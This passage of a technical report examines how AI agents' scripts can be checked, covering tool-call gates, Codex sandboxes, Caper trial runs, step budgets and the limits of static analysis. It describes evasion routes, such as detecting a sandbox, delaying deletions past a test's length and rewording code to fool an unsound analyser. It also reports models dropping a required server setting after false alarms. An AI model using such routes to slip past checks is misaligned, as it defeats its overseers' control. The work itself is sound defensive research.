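Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitoring with static analysis and program rewriting in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). They define static analysis as a check that accepts or rejects every program in finite time, before it runs, and then lets accepted programs run unhindered. By this definition, static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable rules. They also count a simulation as static analysis if it is guaranteed to end with a yes or no.

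The class of rules that Schneider and others had described as enforceable by monitors turned out to include some that no monitor can enforce. The rules a monitor can enforce are those in that class that program rewriting can also enforce. In this report's terms, a monitor can enforce a rule only if violations of it are confirmable.

*Program rewriting* changes a script before it runs so that it can no longer break the rule. A rewriter might insert a path check before every delete call, which builds a monitor into the script. Hamlen and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a special case of rewriting, and note that many systems rewrite programs in ways no monitor could match.

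A rewriter can enforce confidentiality by replacing the secret with 0 before the script starts. The script can then no longer leak the secret, and if it already complied with the rule, it publishes exactly what it would have published. The rewriter doesn't need to find out whether the original script was leaky, so this works even though no algorithm can confirm either compliance or violation. However, this simple rewriting would break any legitimate private use of the secret, such as writing it to a file that only the user can read.

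### Gates on tool calls

Many agents propose actions one at a time, and a gate allows or blocks each one before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the theory of monitors to this setting, where actions such as payments are irreversible. The gate must block every violation and must never alter a sequence of proposals that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute whether any finite sequence of actions is still acceptable. The proof assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?", but in practice those answers often come from a fallible judge.

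A mechanism can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" if it can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives and then release both. A gate that can only allow or block the payment cannot enforce this rule, because the confirmation may never come after the gate allows the payment, and blocking the payment interferes with any agent that would have confirmed it.

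Questions about the rules themselves can also be undecidable. Ray shows that if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every rule set whether it can ever block anything. Two such counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so for each machine there is a rule set that blocks something exactly when the machine halts. The gate can still enforce such rules during a run, since at each step it only updates the counters and checks the result.

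Rules in Ray's decidable fragment can be checked before a run because their counters only go up and each guard compares one counter with a fixed limit. Once a counter has passed its limit, its exact value no longer matters, which leaves finitely many cases to check. These rules can still express a spending cap for each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. The memory needed for the check grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, but the check may take a long time.

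Another limit of gates is that blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next. Ray tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent through text from outside sources. A strict gate with a small language model as its judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. It also blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five to the agent's reactions to being blocked, although chance differences between runs might explain some of them. Either way, logs of ungated runs are not enough to predict how well a gate will work, because they don't contain the agent's reactions to being blocked.

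### Operating-system sandboxes

The most common monitor for agent-written scripts is a sandbox enforced by the operating system. In Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every process the command launches inherits them. Unlike a text search for `os.remove`, the sandbox also covers a script that calls `os.unlink` or starts another program to delete a file, because all of these deletions have to go through the operating system.

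The Codex sandbox lets agents write only to directories the user has approved, and by default blocks outgoing network traffic (Willison, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, 2025). It uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, it uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the system calls that open network connections. According to InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026), Windows had no built-in mechanism that fully met the requirements, so OpenAI built its own. AWS's Strands project offers an open-source alternative, Strands Box, which combines operating-system containment with a policy layer called Dogwood and a way of injecting credentials.

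According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, these limits exist so that users can trust enforcement instead of the agent's intentions, and don't have to confirm every low-risk command. This is a real gain if the operating system's enforcement has no holes. But the limits are coarse. If a user approves writing to `/srv/reports`, a script can delete `jan.csv` there as easily as the ".tmp" files. If the user opens the network so that line 9 of the report script can work, that permission does not determine which data the script may send. If the network stays closed, the script deletes the ".tmp" files and then fails.

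### Trial runs in a snapshot

A trial run lets a reviewer see a command's effects before deciding whether to keep them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that does this for shell commands. The paper gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a project. The project's Makefile determines what gets deleted, so someone who reads only the command can't tell whether it will remove just the build directory or the source code and its history.

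Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, which has networking disabled. It runs the command there under a time limit and records its system calls, but holds back the output. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, reads of protected files such as stored passwords, connection attempts and output. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output, so the command has run exactly once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

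Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a benchmark of 682 development tasks in which an agent can easily do harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, and in 19.7% with no approval step. In the fairest comparison, they replaced the built-in approval classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code with Caper and left the agent and the approving model unchanged. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks.

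They also built a benchmark of 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent purpose secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is a false alarm. They gave the same approving model different kinds of evidence:

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
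|---|---|---|
| The dialogue only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The predictions came from the same model, which read the command and the files it referred to. In this sample, they prevented slightly more harm than observation did, by about four tasks. The difference in false alarms was much larger. The approver blocked most of the harmless tools when it had only a prediction, and almost none when it had seen what they did. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

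Seeing the effects only after they are final is much less useful. YoloFS, one of the systems in the comparison, shows the agent a summary of file changes after each command and lets it undo them. With YoloFS, harm occurred in 35.3% of the tasks with hidden deletions and overwrites, and in 21.2% of the tasks on SABER. The SABER rate was slightly higher than with no approval at all, which Wu and colleagues explain by the fact that nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent. This is plausible, but the difference is only about ten tasks, each system ran each task once, and YoloFS ran in different agent software.

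A trial run shows only one possible run of a program. This is less of a problem for local effects, because Caper keeps the very run it observed. But a tool that behaved well today may behave differently tomorrow, and a script may detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions, or spread them over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

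Remote effects are a harder limit, because restoring a snapshot brings back deleted files but can't take back an email, a payment or an upload. Caper therefore disables the network. It can still report that a script tried to connect, but perhaps not to which host. In one recorded example, the report lists only attempts on port 53, which programs use to look up host names, and these alone don't identify the host. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording proxy that returns placeholder replies. That would reveal more, but a script whose next step depends on the real reply could behave differently in the trial.

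The report script runs into this limit at line 9. In Caper it would list the directory, delete `a.tmp` and `b.tmp`, and fail to post. If the approver allowed this, the files would be gone but the report would not be sent. Running the script again with the network on would post a list without the two deleted files.

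## Do time limits and finite memory remove the obstacle?

The impossibility proofs don't rule out an algorithm that works out everything a script will do on a given machine, because real computers have limited time and memory. But the obvious algorithm takes far too long to use. If a time limit makes the question answerable, no algorithm that is always right can do much better, in the worst case, than running the script until the limit.

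### Every finite machine repeats itself

A computer with m bits of state, counting everything that can affect its next step, including the disk, has 2ᵐ possible configurations. If nothing reaches it from outside, it must stop or repeat a configuration within 2ᵐ steps, like the machine confined to 500 cells of tape, and after a repeat it loops. A script that hasn't deleted F within 2ᵐ steps never will, so an analyser can decide whether the script deletes F by simulating that many steps.

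A deterministic program with 64 bits of state must halt or repeat a configuration within about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. Simulating that many steps at a billion per second takes about 585 years, and each additional bit doubles the time. Sixty-four bits is 8 bytes, less than the text `import os` occupies. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible configurations has about 41 billion digits.

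The same principle holds when the program receives network replies. The analyser then has to explore every configuration that some sequence of replies could lead to, but there are still at most 2ᵐ of them.

With finite memory, the Goldbach script cannot search forever. If it finds no counterexample, `n` eventually becomes too large to store and the script stops with an error, without deleting anything. Whether it can break the rule on a particular laptop is therefore decidable, but unless someone proves the conjecture, the only known way to find out is to carry out the search.

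The analyser also needs memory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that checking any finite computer takes a much larger one, which would in turn need a still larger one to check it. Pérez-Acle proves only that a checker that is always right about scripts using m bits of state must use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. Otherwise one of those scripts could contain the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. About 2m bits are enough, m for the simulated machine and m for a step counter, so "much larger" overstates the memory needed, and the real difficulty is time.

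### What changes with a budget

A *budget* is a fixed limit on the number of steps a script may run. With a budget of T steps, the reviewer only asks whether the script deletes F in its first T steps, and an analyser can decide this by simulating those steps. For the confidentiality rule, it simulates two runs, one for each value of the secret. For the response rule, it simulates one run for each request the reviewer wants to cover. If a rule must hold on every input, the number of cases is still finite, because a script can read only a limited amount of input in T steps, but the number of cases can double with each bit the script reads.

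These rules differ from the original ones. A script that deletes F at step T + 1 obeys the new rule but breaks the old one. The difference is harmless if the computer stops the script at step T, but not if the limit applies only to a test beforehand. Pérez-Acle gives a simple program that counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3, so whoever picks d can place the action beyond the end of any fixed-length test.

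The limit must also cover whatever the script starts. A script could launch a second process that outlives it, or save its progress to a file so that the agent's next script can continue. If an agent may submit a hundred scripts of T steps each, it has 100T steps available.

Like a monitor, a limit can stop a program before it finishes its work. If the nine-line report script reaches its limit after deleting `a.tmp`, `b.tmp` remains and nobody receives the list of names. A script that moves data by deleting the old copy before writing the new one could lose the data.

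### Why a checker can't always beat the run

Many scripts take no time to judge. If a script contains no loop and no way of deleting anything, an analyser can clear it without simulating a single step, whatever the budget. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 says that no analyser can be both always right and always fast. *Suppose an analyser correctly decides, for every script and every T, whether the script deletes F within T steps. Then for every T there is a script, whose length grows only with the logarithm of T, on which the analyser needs a number of steps roughly proportional to T.*

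The proof adapts `opposite`, the program that defeated `halts`:

```
1  import os
2  T = 1000000000000
3  if check(own_text(), T) == "safe":
4      os.remove("F")
```

The script includes the analyser's full code as the function `check`, which returns "safe" if the script it is given doesn't delete F within T steps and "unsafe" if it does. The function `own_text` rebuilds the script's text from data inside the script, without opening a file. Every Turing-complete language allows this. As before, we assume that F exists and that the script has permission to delete it.

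Suppose `check` finishes well before step T. If it returns "safe", the script deletes F within the budget, so the answer is wrong. If it returns "unsafe", the script stops without deleting anything, so the answer is wrong again. An analyser that is always right must therefore keep working on this script until too little of the budget remains to run line 4. It can then correctly answer "safe", because the computer will have stopped the script on line 3.

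Only the number on line 2 depends on T. A budget of 10¹² steps lasts about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. Adding seven zeros to line 2 raises this to about 317 years and increases the analyser's work in the same proportion.

The theorem assumes a machine on which a script can rebuild its own text and run the analyser's code without slowing it down too much. The bound "roughly proportional to T" holds if the slowdown is at most a constant factor, as on an idealised machine that reads any memory cell in one step. If running the analyser inside a script squared the number of steps, the same argument would show only that the analyser needs about √T steps.

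The alternative to such a check is to run the script in a sandbox for T steps and block the deletion if the script attempts it. Pérez-Acle concludes that a check before the run that always answers, and answers correctly, can't be faster than this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound is in steps rather than seconds, so an analyser on faster hardware can still finish first. The theorem also doesn't cover average scripts.

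It also doesn't prevent an analyser from being both fast and sound. If `check` quickly answers "unsafe" about the script above, the script deletes nothing, so the error is a false alarm, which soundness allows.

Pérez-Acle also applies the theorem to finite machines by setting T to 2ᵐ. An analyser that is right about the first 2ᵐ steps of every script needs a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ on some script whose length is proportional to m. This doesn't quite show that the 585 years are unavoidable, because the difficult script contains the analyser and may need more than m bits of memory to run it. For scripts that do fit into m bits, nobody has ruled out a much faster method. Ruling one out would settle P versus PSPACE, the open question of whether every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory also has a fast solution. Most specialists expect the answer to be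 no.

### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network of computers that all run the programs its users submit, and it limits each program to a computation budget. Its whitepaper explains why in the section *Computation And Turing-Completeness* (Ethereum, 2014). The network's language allows infinite loops, so a malicious user might shut the computers down by submitting a program that never ends. Because of the halting problem, the computers can't reliably detect such programs in advance.

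Ethereum's *The latest EVM* (2014) describes the solution. The sender of a transaction states a maximum number of steps and pays for all of them in advance. Each step uses one unit of *gas*, though in later versions different instructions use different amounts. If the program finishes early, the sender gets the money for the unused gas back. If the gas runs out, the network undoes everything the program did but keeps the fee. Whoever runs the program therefore knows the maximum cost beforehand without analysing the code. The whitepaper is out of date in other respects, but Ethereum notes that its 2022 change of consensus method barely changed the virtual machine, which executes programs.

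Gas avoids the half-finished work that a time limit can cause elsewhere, because everything a program changes is in a ledger that the network controls and can restore. On an ordinary computer, a snapshot like Caper's can undo only local effects. A gas limit also doesn't show what a program will do with its steps, and a program that gives away its owner's money can finish well within the limit.

### AI systems that always halt

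Melo and colleagues propose building a limit into the AI system itself, either through a counter that forces the whole system into a final state or through a mechanism inside the model with the same effect. The software around a language model already stops it after a fixed number of steps, because the model might never produce the marker that ends its answer. But an agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, and that loop may have no limit.

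They argue that a system that always halts can be checked. If its input is always L bits long, a checker can run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and use a function to classify each output as acceptable or unacceptable. They concede that this is usually impractical, and add that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned.

They also write, more generally, that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable. This needs a limit on the inputs as well. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample:

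```
1  def q(n):
2      if halts_within(M, w, n):
3          return 1
4      return 0
```

As before, `halts_within` simulates the machine M on w for n steps, so `q` finishes on every input. But `q` returns 0 on every input exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program that always finishes also always returns 0. A counter with the same limit for every input avoids this problem because it also limits how much of the input the system can read.

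They also suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with time from the system's reward, so that beyond some point continuing is never worthwhile. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system acts to maximise that reward, and whether an AI system pursues the goal its designers specified is what they set out to verify. An external counter halts the system regardless of its goal.

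Melo and colleagues accept that real computers are finite, but answer that the limit should be tractable, such as 2⁸⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, however, 2⁸⁰ steps take about 38 million years, so a limit would have to be far lower to help a reviewer.

### How often do hard cases occur?

Everything so far concerns the worst case, which a reviewer might reasonably hope never to meet. Pérez-Acle tested whether this hope holds on the same 2.2 million random programs he used for the confidentiality rule. He generated 200,000 at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine with a few registers and one forbidden instruction. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they eventually executed the forbidden instruction.

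He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and cleared it if nothing forbidden had happened. With 8 steps, this test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24. With 16 steps it missed 2.9% of the longest unsafe programs, and with 32 steps 0.2%. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every length, the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6.

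Pérez-Acle's method makes the test look more accurate than it is. He included a program in the error rates only if it halted, provably repeated itself, or was clearly safe from its text. Excluding the rest was honest, since nobody knew whether they were safe, but a program that does something forbidden after a very long time is likely to be among those excluded.

The larger problem is that agents don't write random instructions. A random program that does something forbidden usually does it early, because it has to reach the forbidden instruction before it ends or gets stuck in a loop. Useful scripts often do their work first and delete things last. A script that converts a million records and then removes the originals may run for billions of steps before its first deletion, even though its author has no bad intentions. Pérez-Acle himself says the simulations don't estimate how deployed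 agents behave.

His results were different for programs written to defeat a checker. He built the script from Theorem 3 for each of eight checkers and ran it with eight budgets, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole budget was right every time, but the other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the budget, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin. Each program was only a few hundred characters long.

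An agent would need to know the checker's code to write such a program. It would need to know much less to get past a test of fixed length, because it could put a long countdown before the deletion.

### Tiny programs with very long runs

A short program can run for a long time before it halts, so a reviewer can't use a script's length to decide how long to test it. The *busy beaver* problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows why. It concerns Turing machines with n states and two symbols that start on a blank tape. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting, excluding those that run forever.

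The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. There are 16,679,880,978,201 machines with five states, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them. A program that fits in six characters of text can therefore run for 47 million steps and then stop. With six states, no test could run long enough to reach the record. If N is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), some six-state machine halts only after more steps than the value of a tower of N twos.

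No algorithm can compute a safe test length for every n. If one could compute an upper bound on S(n) for each n, however loose, a reviewer could run any n-state machine for that many steps and conclude that it would never halt if it hadn't halted by then. This would solve the halting problem.

Machines that never halt can be just as hard to identify by watching them run. One five-state machine behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so working out S(25) would mean settling the conjecture.

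Yet people did settle every five-state machine. The mathematician Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Blanchard and colleagues reduced the problem to 181,385,789 machines and checked the whole proof with Rocq (then called Coq). Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, and general methods dealt with the rest. Almost all of these methods find a set of configurations that includes every one the machine can reach, and perhaps many it can't, but none in which it halts. Such a set proves that the machine runs forever, without anyone having to follow it step by step.

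## What does an analyser give up in order always to answer?

People could write individual proofs for the few five-state machines that general methods left open, but an analyser that works without human help has no one to pass hard scripts to. If it must give a verdict on every script, some of its verdicts will be wrong.

An analyser that always stops can't be both sound and complete for an undecidable rule. Suppose that such an analyser existed for the rule "never delete F". It would clear every script that can't delete F, because it is complete, and no script that can, because it is sound. It would therefore decide whether a script can delete F, which the halting problem rules out. The same argument applies to every undecidable rule. By Pérez-Acle's counterpart of Rice's theorem, these include every rule about visible behaviour that some scripts obey and others break.

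If an analyser may never stop, the reviewer waiting for it can't tell whether an answer will come. For the rule about F, even letting the analyser run forever isn't enough, because no algorithm, however long it runs, can confirm every script that keeps the rule. In practice the reviewer sets a deadline. If a script is still undecided by then, the reviewer can refuse it, which risks a false alarm, or clear it, which risks a miss.

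If the analyser gives up completeness, the reviewer gets refusals that don't show whether a script is dangerous or just too hard to analyse. If it gives up soundness, some harmful scripts get the same clean verdict as harmless ones, and the reviewer may not find out until they do damage. Giving up soundness is still reasonable for some purposes. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) concerns a tool that looks for data races, bugs in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time. Earlier theorems about such tools had mostly concerned soundness, but this one concerns completeness, meaning whether the reported races are real. A programmer who has more bugs than they have time to fix can use such a tool even if it misses some.

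### Three analysers on five scripts

The effect of these choices is visible even in small variants of the nine-line report script. The rule is "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`", and we assume `/srv/reports` is an ordinary directory, not a link.

- *Text search* refuses any script that contains `os.remove`.
- *Path values* works out every piece of text that each variable in a file path could hold. A value from outside the script, such as REPORT_DIR, could be any text, and a name from `os.listdir` could be any text without a slash. The analyser assumes that either branch of an `if` can run. It refuses the script if any resulting delete path lies outside `/srv/reports`, or if the script calls a function for which it has no description.
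- *100 routes* follows up to 100 of the routes a run could take through the code, with at most ten passes through any loop. It picks outside values that lead down each route, refuses the script if one of them ends in a forbidden deletion, and otherwise clears it.

| Script | Can it break the rule? | Text search | Path values | 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with the directory from REPORT_DIR | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
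| Line 3 sets `folder` to `/srv/reports` | No | Refuses (false alarm) | Clears | Clears |
| Line 3 sets `folder` to `/home/anna`, and line 7 calls `os.unlink` | Yes | Clears (miss) | Refuses | Refuses |
| `folder` is `/srv/reports`, but changes to `/home/anna` if `region == "us"` | No | Refuses (false alarm) | Refuses (false alarm) | Clears |
| `folder` is `/srv/reports`, but the thousandth pass through the loop also removes `/home/anna/notes.txt` | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Clears (miss) |
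| Total | | 2 false alarms, 1 miss | 1 false alarm, 0 misses | 0 false alarms, 1 miss |

Text search raises false alarms because it ignores where the file is, and it misses deletions because it recognises only one name for the delete function. The path-values analyser raises a false alarm on the fourth script, where `region` is always "eu" and the directory never changes. The route explorer evaluates the test on `region` and clears that script, but it stops long before the thousandth pass of the loop in the fifth. It would become sound if it refused every script with routes left to explore. But a directory can hold any number of files, so the loop always leaves some routes unexplored, and the explorer would refuse all five scripts.

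All of these totals except the zero under path values depend on which scripts are in the table. The path-values analyser computes an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every effect the script can have and may contain others. If no effect in the set breaks the rule, the script can't break it either.

### How a loop loses the deciding fact

A better version of the path-value analyser would evaluate the test on `region` and clear the fourth script. Other false alarms are harder to remove because they come from how analysers handle loops.

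*Abstract interpretation*, the standard theory for building sound analysers, replaces a program's values with summaries. A common summary for a number is an interval, written [lowest, highest]. Consider an analyser that uses intervals on this script:

```
1  import os
2  x = 10
3  while x > 1:
4      x = x - 2
5  if x > 0:
6      os.remove("/home/anna/notes.txt")
```

In a real run, `x` is 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally 0, so line 6 never executes. The analyser starts with [10, 10]. After one pass, `x` could be 10 or 8, and the analyser merges these into [8, 10]. Further passes give [6, 10], [4, 10], [2, 10] and [0, 10], after which nothing changes. The loop ends only when `x` is at most 1, which narrows [0, 10] to [0, 1]. The analyser therefore has to allow for `x` being 1 at line 5, and it refuses the script. It would have cleared the script if it had tracked that `x` is always even.

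Keeping the exact values would be easy here, since there are only six. But if line 2 started from 10¹², there would be about half a trillion, and if the number came from outside the script, there would be no limit. An interval needs only two numbers, however long the loop runs. Intervals can still take many passes to stop changing, so practical analysers often *widen* them, for example by dropping a bound that keeps moving, which loses still more information.

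Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses* (2015), trace the loss to the loop's exit test. The test selects the low end of the interval, where the real values have a gap between 0 and 2 that an interval can't record. The paper also shows that merging alone doesn't cause the loss, since [0, 10] is the tightest interval around the six real values.

They call an analysis complete *for a particular program* if its result is the tightest possible summary of what the program does. If a summary can express the rule exactly, every alarm from such an analysis is real. They suggest ranking alarms lower when they come from analyses that nobody can prove complete for the program. For a reviewer, this would separate some of the scripts that can really break the rule from those that are only hard to analyse.

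A summary that recorded whether `x` is odd or even would clear the script above but fail on others. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that every method of summarising is incomplete for some program, apart from two useless extremes. One keeps all the exact values, and the other answers "don't know" about everything. They also prove that, for any other method, no algorithm can list exactly the programs for which the method is complete, or exactly those for which it is incomplete.

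### Same behaviour, different verdict

Suppose the agent had written the loop as `while x > 0: x = x - 1`. Again `x` ends at 0 and the script deletes nothing. The intervals again grow to [0, 10], but this loop ends only when `x` is at most 0, which leaves [0, 0]. The analyser clears this script, although it refused one with the same effects.

This pair of loops comes from *Abstract Extensionality* (2020), by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues. For every method of summarising except the two extremes, they construct two programs that compute the same thing but get different results from the analysis. A semantic property can't distinguish such programs, so "this analyser clears the script" is not a semantic property, even when the analyser's rule is entirely about behaviour.

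An analyser can also treat equivalent scripts differently when neither contains a loop. Giacobazzi and colleagues give an example with an analyser that records only whether a number is negative, zero or positive. If `y` is 2 and `z` is 3, the analyser can infer that `x = y * z` makes `x` positive, because a product of positive numbers is positive. It can't infer this from `x = y * (z - 1) + y`, which also gives 6. Subtracting 1 from a positive number can give zero or a positive number, and the analyser has no summary for "zero or positive", so it records `z - 1` as "any number". If a deletion depends on `x < 0`, the analyser approves the script with the first formula and rejects the one with the second.

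Users find incompleteness confusing. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, calls some incomplete methods brittle because their success can depend on program details that seem not to matter. Two agents given the same task may write equally harmless scripts that get opposite verdicts.

Someone can also exploit the effect on purpose. For a wide class of analyses, Bruni and colleagues describe a mechanical transformation that turns any program the analysis handles precisely into an equivalent one that triggers false alarms. They connect this to obfuscation, the practice of making code hard to analyse. An agent gains little by doing this to a sound analyser, because the false alarms get its program refused. But an unsound analyser can clear a harmful script because of how it is worded, as the text search did with the script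 that used `os.unlink`.

An honest author can use the same freedom to rewrite a script until the analyser clears it. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this. Even for one fixed set of inputs, no algorithm can list all the programs on which an analysis loses no precision, but an algorithm can list enough of them to include at least one for each behaviour that occurs in the class. This doesn't give the author a method for rewriting a particular script, because the paper's transformations may change what a program does.

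### Soundiness

The path-value analyser is sound partly because it rejects scripts that call functions it has no description of. Real tools are seldom that strict. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they knew of no sound whole-program analyser for industrial software in any mainstream language. They proposed the word *soundy* for tools that over-approximate most of a language but deliberately ignore a few features that specialists know to be difficult. These commonly include reflection (choosing a class or function by name while the program runs), code loaded or assembled during the run, and native calls (which pass control to compiled code outside the analyser's view). Unless it can work out in advance what text `eval` will execute as code, a soundy analyser may treat the call as doing nothing.

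A tool could handle all of these soundly by assuming that they can do anything. Livshits and colleagues explain that the results would then usually be too vague to use, and that the analysis would often be too slow because it would have to track so many possibilities. Smaragdakis, a co-author, adds in his slides that published soundness proofs cover a limited version of a language that leaves out the features that cause the trouble.

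The omitted features are common. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) counted 1,423 reflective calls in 16 Java programs, or about 89 per program. Livshits and colleagues note that almost all JavaScript programs above a certain size use `eval`.

One defence of soundy tools is that many users can tolerate omissions, including programmers who want code completion or a list of likely bugs. That seems right for those uses, but not for a reviewer who approves scripts. A programmer can type a function name that the editor fails to suggest, but if an analyser misses a deletion, the reviewer approves a script that destroys files.

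Python makes such omissions easy to run into:

```
1  import os
2  action = getattr(os, os.environ["ACTION"])
3  action("/home/anna/notes.txt")
```

Line 2 looks up a function by a name that comes from outside the script. If ACTION is "stat", line 3 only reads information about the file, but if it is "remove", line 3 deletes the file. An analyser that ignores calls it can't resolve would miss this possible deletion, so a sound analyser has to refuse to approve the script. Native code matters just as much, since standard Python implements `os.remove` in C. Somebody has to describe the effects of each such function by hand, and the analyser is only as sound as those descriptions.

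The problem is worse in shell scripts. A shell can also execute text with `eval` or run whatever command a variable names, but even a simple script consists mostly of calls to other programs, such as `rm`, `make` and `curl`. An analyser that left out native code would miss nearly everything a shell script does to files and networks.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a sensible over-approximation for the scripts that come with agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. The method summarises file paths and network hosts as patterns and compares them with the permissions that the skill declares. But Metere also claims that, for mainstream scripting languages, the set of effects is finite and computable and that existing analysers already produce it. The exact set is not computable in general, because computing it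 would solve the halting problem. It need not be finite either, since the report script alone can delete files from an unlimited number of possible directories. An analyser can finitely describe a larger set, but comparing that set with the declared permissions guarantees containment only if the analyser leaves out no possible effect.

The tools also don't usually warn about what they have omitted. A call graph records which functions can call which others. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) compared the call graphs from three Java tools, WALA, OPAL and Soot, with calls recorded while programs ran, and examined 1,459 calls that were missing from the graphs. In one small example, a program stores the class name "Target" in a variable, creates an object of that class by reflection and calls one of its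 methods. OPAL resolves such names only when they are constants, so it missed the call. It issued no warning, and a user could easily conclude that the method never runs.

Rafieian and colleagues had a language model trace calls that analysis tools had missed back to the lines of the tools' code that caused the omissions, and insert warnings there. On programs outside the training set, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the unsoundness. This is considerably better than giving no warning, but some unsoundness still goes unflagged, so a verdict without warnings can be unsound.

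### Measured error rates

Researchers often measure call graphs by *precision*, the share of reported calls that are real, and *recall*, the share of real calls that the tool reports. Low recall leads to missed deletions, because the tool leaves out functions that seem never to run. Low precision leads to false alarms about deletions that can't happen.

For Python, *PyCG* (2021) compared its tool's output with hand-made call graphs of real packages. *NoCFG* (2021) used calls recorded while running the tests of five open-source projects, and *CPyGraph* (2026) used a purpose-built benchmark.

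| Tool | What the test compared it with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PyCG* | Hand-made graphs of real packages | Over 98% | 69.9% |
| *NoCFG* | Calls recorded during project tests | 89.66% | 89.01% |
| *CPyGraph* (default setting) | Its own benchmark | 91.40% | 100% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Tests exercise only part of a project, so some of the calls counted as false positives for *NoCFG* may be possible, and its measured precision is a lower bound. *NoCFG* attributes the missing recall to its lack of support for reflection. It also notes that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a graph in which every function can call every other one misses nothing.

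The 100% in the last row should also be read with caution. On an independent set of 112 very small programs, *CPyGraph* found every call in 103 programs and reported no false calls in 111. PyCG had the same counts but recovered only about 70% of the calls in real packages. A good score on small test programs therefore doesn't show that a tool is nearly sound on ordinary code.

Tests on code written by language models have so far mostly looked for security weaknesses, not for file and network effects. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested Semgrep and Bandit, two tools that search Python code for risky patterns. On a benchmark of 140 tasks, the tools flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed the security tests, so a clean report from a pattern search can be weak evidence that a program is safe. Many of the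 weaknesses in this benchmark, such as a missing permission check, have no recognisable pattern in the text. Delete calls are easier to find this way, so the 5.6% figure doesn't estimate how many of them a tool would catch.

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a human expert checked a sample of alarms from projects written by language models and judged 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's to be real. (CodeQL also tracks how data moves through a program.) This kind of audit can't reveal missed vulnerabilities, because it examines only the code that the tools flagged.

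False alarms can do harm when an agent acts on them. Lunghi and colleagues gave models the analysers' alerts as they wrote code. In one group of tasks, the specification required a web server to accept connections from other machines, and Semgrep warned against that setting. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although they had been instructed to put the task first. In another group, where the tasks had been chosen to trigger alerts, this feedback significantly raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts in all 12 comparisons. A separate security assessment confirmed a significant gain in only 2.

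### Ten thousand scripts

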